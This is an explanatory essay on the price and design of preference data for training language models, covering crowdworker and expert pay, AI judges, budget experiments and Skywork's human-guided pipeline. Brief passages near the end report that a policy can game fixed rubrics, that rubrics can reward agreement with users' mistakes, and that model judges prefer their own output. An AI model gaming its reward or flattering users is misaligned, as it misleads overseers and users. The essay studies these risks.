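### Published prices

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, which would cost \$36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents a label. Computing for the same run cost about \$25, so they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels much further. The \$36 is not what they paid their contractors, and the work, judging two-second clips of a video game, takes no special skill.

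Text takes longer to judge. In 2022, Anthropic spent at least \$60,000 on crowdworkers for a red-teaming dataset, in which people try to make a chatbot give harmful answers. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Human or Synthetic?* that each item cost \$1.30 to \$1.55, depending on whether the version of the dataset has 45,000 or 39,000 items.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, put the cost of a labelled pair at \$0.10 to \$0.70. Their company, Skywork AI, had fewer than 20 annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Over nine months, this comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and at most about \$80,000. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay, so the labour was worth more than that.

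These figures mainly cover the annotators' time. A developer who buys from a data company pays for much more, and Lambert's *Preference Data* puts a smaller contract at about \$500,000. If the developer throws away the first two of six equal batches, each remaining label costs 50% more. Lambert adds that some data companies delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Buyers also have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. A team that isn't ready when the labels arrive may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

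### Expert pay and total spending

Specialists cost far more than crowdworkers. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys \$400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers \$400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged across platforms from \$24 an hour at Volga Partners to \$300 at Surge AI on 4 December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people got.

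Mercor, a large supplier of training data, hires professionals to produce it. The Information reported that Mercor's revenue was \$614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% came from AI model developers, and Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. At that ratio, a lawyer paid \$400 an hour earns about \$33 for a five-minute comparison, and the developer pays Mercor about \$50.

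An often-repeated figure for total spending is about \$1 billion a year for each major laboratory. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's blog post, attributes it to a 2025 TIME investigation. Model developers paid Mercor roughly \$560 million in six months, and Mercor has several large competitors, so an industry total in the billions is plausible. But much of this money pays for written answers, scoring criteria and tests of models, so we can't tell from these totals what a laboratory spends on comparisons.

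The way this work is organised may also affect its quality. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, whose first Mercor project ended within days after she started. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a briefing 45 minutes after she signed. She rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. One person's account can't show how common this is, but labels from the end of such a shift are presumably less reliable.

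### A budget for five rounds

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons in each of five rounds, with three annotators judging every pair at \$1.30 a label. Each round costs 100,000 × 3 × \$1.30 = \$390,000, and the whole run costs \$1.95 million. The total is very sensitive to the price of a label:

| Price of one label | Where the price comes from | Cost of 1.5 million labels |
|---|---|---|
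| \$0.10 | Bottom of Skywork's range | \$150,000 |
| \$0.70 | Top of Skywork's range | \$1.05 million |
| \$1.30 | Red-teaming data from 2022 | \$1.95 million |
| \$50 | Five minutes of a lawyer's time | \$75 million |

Time is also a constraint. Skywork's annotators would need ten to fourteen years to produce 1.5 million labels. To finish each round in a month, the developer would need about 70,000 labels a week, more than 20 times Skywork's pace.

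The developer can save money most easily by no longer labelling every pair three times. If annotators flip 25% of labels at random, a majority vote of three is still wrong 16% of the time. By the label multiplier for noise, 100,000 majority votes are worth about 47,000 clean comparisons, whereas the same 300,000 labels spread over different pairs are worth 75,000. The developer still needs some repeated labels to measure agreement, but getting three labels on 5% of the pairs and one on the rest would cut the cost of the run from \$1.95 million to \$715,000. Each round's labels would then be worth at most 27,500 clean comparisons, so the developer would have to decide whether to spend some of the saving on more pairs.

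Choosing more informative comparisons could save more, if the tenfold gain that Asghari and colleagues found with simulated labels holds for real annotators.

### How AI feedback works

With AI feedback, a language model does the annotator's job:

1. The policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. The developer gives a second model, the judge, the prompt, both answers and instructions for comparing them.
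3. The judge picks the better answer, often after writing out its reasons.
4. The developer repeats the question with the answers in a different order, because a judge may favour whichever comes first, and takes the majority verdict.
5. The verdict goes into the training data as an ordinary comparison, for a reward model or for DPO.

Collecting 100,000 new comparisons in each of five rounds would cost \$5,000 to \$10,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' prices of about \$0.01 to \$0.02 a pair. A developer can then afford to renew the labels as often as the policy changes, so AI feedback greatly reduces the problem of outdated labels. Having the AI judge label each pair several times also reduces random error at little cost. It does much less to reduce systematic bias, because a biased judge will favour the same wrong kind of answer each time.

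*RLAIF vs. RLHF* by Harrison Lee and colleagues (2023), an early comparison of human and AI feedback, used equal numbers of human-labelled and AI-labelled examples. Banerjee and colleagues object that this ignores the difference in price. They estimate that one human label costs as much as 67 to 130 synthetic pairs.

### Equal budgets instead of equal numbers

Banerjee and colleagues therefore gave each kind of data the same budget. They trained three open base models with seven or eight billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, answering helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers in a dataset, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

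An 8-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic data by playing users with randomly chosen personas, writing the conversations or posts, and ending each with two candidate answers. A 32-billion-parameter judge compared each pair 32 times, which made up about 99% of the cost. A single comparison per pair would have cut the cost of a helpfulness pair from one cent to about 0.05 cents.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
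|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| \$400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| \$1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| \$13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off or got worse. At \$1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness had fallen from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence had risen from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest treating these broken-off answers as an easily checked warning sign, but not as a rule for when to stop.

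Models trained on up to \$1,000 of the best human helpfulness data, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, did hardly better than untrained models. At \$13,000, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama won 59% of comparisons after training on \$13,000 of human data and 72% at its best with synthetic data. Qwen won 41% before any training but only 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, which seem to have damaged a skill it already had. After training on 12,000, it won 53%.

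Splitting \$13,000 between the two sources didn't help either. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that they outnumbered human ones by almost seven to one on helpfulness even when 95% of the money went to human labels. With the mixtures, Llama won only 52% to 56% of its summary comparisons, less than with either source alone. In nearly every other case, the mixtures did worse than the better of the two sources. The experiment tested only shuffling both kinds of data into one run, and human labels might be worth more if used to correct the AI judge.

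The source of the human data mattered a great deal. Models trained on SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit scores, did worse than untrained models. Restricting the topics, filtering by score and taking only one pair from each post didn't fix this. Reddit users upvote jokes and early comments as well as helpful ones, and their comments don't read like a chatbot's answers.

#### The borrowed price and the AI judge

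The \$1.30 price comes from red-teaming, not from the human datasets that produced these curves. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from \$1.00 to \$1.60, which made little difference, but published prices vary far more. At the bottom of Skywork's range, 10,000 human comparisons would cost \$1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget. But HelpSteer3's examples average more than 1,000 tokens, so careful annotators might well charge more than \$1.30. The experiment tested no human helpfulness budget between \$1,000 and \$13,000, so the human data may have become competitive well before \$13,000.

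The two kinds of data differ in their answers as well as their labels. OpenAI collected its human-labelled summaries in 2020 from human writers and much weaker models, and the reference summaries in the test come from the same collection. A model that imitated that collection perfectly would win about half the time, close to the rate Qwen and Llama achieved with this data. The summary result may therefore depend more on who wrote the answers than on who judged them. To isolate the effect of the judge, researchers would need human and AI labels for the same pairs.

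A language model also judged the final comparisons, and it may share preferences with the model that labelled the synthetic data. The usual bias towards longer answers can't explain the helpfulness result, because models trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens an answer, compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3. On summaries, the judge was told to penalise padding, which may have favoured the shorter style of the models trained on synthetic data.

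Two of the paper's authors checked 50 of the judge's comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the judge's choices matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, and the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge's choices matched theirs 78% and 66% of the time, and the two agreed with each other 60% of the time. The judge seems about as good as another annotator, but with 50 comparisons per task, each figure could easily be off by ten points.

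The practical result still looks fairly solid for small budgets. A developer with a few hundred dollars and a small model should probably buy synthetic data. The right choice is much less clear for a laboratory with millions of dollars and a far better model, because the synthetic data here came from a single small generator and the gains from it may have levelled off for that reason.

### Sending only the hard comparisons to people

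A developer can also use the AI judge for the easy comparisons and pay people to label the rest. Suppose the judge labels 100,000 pairs for \$1,000, and people relabel the 15% where its repeated votes are most divided. At \$1.30 per human label, the total is \$20,500, compared with \$130,000 for one human label on every pair. The real saving would be smaller because hard pairs take longer to label. At \$5 for each hard label, the total would be \$76,000.

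Consistent votes can still be wrong, which is the weakness of this plan. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data, the labelling judge's votes matched its own majority 92% of the time, well above the rate at which their evaluation judge agreed with people. If a judge always picks the answer that sounds more confident, its votes will be unanimous and no person will see those pairs.

Having people check a random sample of the supposedly easy pairs would help catch this. Checking 1,000 pairs would cost \$1,300 and would estimate how often people disagree with the judge, accurate to within about three percentage points. These checks won't reveal a bias that the people share with the judge.

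### A human-checked core with automatic expansion

Skywork combined the two kinds of labour differently. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million comparisons from public datasets, most of them containing AI-written text, and used a small human-checked set to decide which ones to trust. They repeated the following steps eight times:

1. People labelled a "gold" set. They could use search engines and AI tools but had to make the final decision themselves.
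2. A reward model trained on pairs that language models had labelled, and the gold set showed where it went wrong.
3. The system searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to its mistakes. It fetched up to eight for each gold pair the reward model got wrong. For a pair it got right, it fetched four if the model's confidence was 60% and one if it was 90%.
4. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples.

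After that, the process ran without people. One filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with a reward model trained only on gold data and with either the AI judges or the best reward model so far. The whole process kept 26 million pairs.

This is nearly the opposite of sending hard comparisons to people. Language models did the extra labelling aimed at the reward model's weak spots, while people mostly checked objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide.

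In a test of the first round, filtering by people raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. By the eighth round, the reward model scored 79 with human-guided filtering and 74 without any human guidance. Reversing the labels that the process had judged wrong raised the human-guided score to 83. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement.

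The gain came largely from how people checked the answers. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. With notes from language models on what a good answer should contain, the gain rose to 1.1 points, and with search engines and AI tools it rose to 3.2. A developer on a fixed budget may therefore do better with fewer labels from people with the time and tools to check facts than with many quick opinions.

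Liu and colleagues also measured how often different methods reproduced the gold labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures probably overstate how well the combined methods work, because people with AI tools produced the gold labels. Tests outside the gold set are more convincing. On a separate set of human comparisons, the best of the new reward models agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

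The case for human checking may also weaken as AI judges improve. A combination of all the language models in the project, including some of the strongest of 2025, averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as Skywork's main eight-billion-parameter reward model. Running them all on millions of answers would cost far more than running one small reward model.

#### Splitting a budget three ways

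Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting with three prices, for example \$0.50 per human label, \$0.05 per AI label guided by human examples, and \$0.01 per automatically filtered pair. For a budget of \$50,000, they propose 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided AI labels and several million filtered pairs. That plan exceeds the budget, because the human and guided labels alone cost \$50,000. The budget would cover 50,000 human labels (\$25,000), 200,000 guided labels (\$10,000) and 1.5 million filtered pairs (\$15,000).

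The example uses existing public comparisons. A developer judging a new policy's answers would also have to generate them, and might need new human examples when the policy starts writing answers unlike the old ones.

### Written scoring criteria

An expert can write down what a good answer must contain and let a language model do the grading, instead of choosing between answers. According to 凤凰网, hundreds of people on Katya's first project wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took several hours. AI companies pay for this because there is no objective test for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

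Criteria have the advantage of being reusable. Suppose a writer spends three hours writing criteria for one prompt at \$45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement Katya saw. At Mercor's ratio of pay to revenue, the developer pays about \$200. If the policy answers that prompt 1,000 times during training, the criteria cost 20 cents per answer, plus the computing for the judge. The criteria also still apply when the policy's style changes, so they are less likely than old comparisons to go out of date.

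But a fixed list of criteria gives a fixed reward, which a policy can learn to exploit. If the criteria for a legal memo give points for naming a statute, a deadline and a next step, a memo can earn full marks and still get the law wrong. The expert may have left accuracy off the list because it seemed too obvious to mention. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a rubric can also reward agreement with users' mistakes. Developers probably need experts to reread high-scoring answers and revise the criteria during a run, which brings back some of the cost of human feedback.

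### Which biases AI judges copy and which they add

AI judges pick up some human biases because they learn from human writing and human comparisons. These can include preferences for long answers, confident wording and agreement. When a developer puts human-labelled examples in the judge's prompt, as Skywork did, the aim is for the judge to copy people's preferences, but it also copies any bias in the examples.

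Careful checking can reduce this. One benchmark includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style. Skywork's main eight-billion-parameter model picked the better answer in 87% of these pairs, against 42% to 63% for the earlier reward models in the comparison.

Other biases come from the judge itself. Some judges favour the answer in a particular position, which developers can mostly cancel out by randomising the order. Liu and colleagues found that different language models had strong biases of their own when labelling data, so they combined verdicts from several. When one model labels everything, its quirks affect the whole dataset, whereas the quirks of individual human annotators partly cancel out across a large group.

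Language models also influenced the human labels in Skywork's process, because they wrote the notes on what each good answer should contain and annotators had to follow those notes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences.

Repeated voting can make a small bias much larger. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. In a majority vote of 32, with ties dropped, the longer answer wins about 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward bonus rises from 0.41 to 2.2. The majority vote removes most of the judge's randomness, which showed that its preference for the longer answer was slight. A developer can avoid this by training on the share of votes each answer received instead of only the winner.

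Model judges may also favour their own work. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, the research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models averaged 65% when graded by the standards for human work. A November follow-up, Hong (2026), tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

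These were work tasks rather than comparisons collected for training, so they don't show how much self-preference distorts AI feedback. The risk is greatest when the judge and the policy come from the same model. A judge that favours its own wording could then make the policy's answers less varied, just as annotators' preference for familiar text can. Using a judge from a different model family should reduce the problem, unless both models learned the same habits from similar data. Developers can test for self-preference by including human answers that experts have already rated better and counting how often the judge rejects them.
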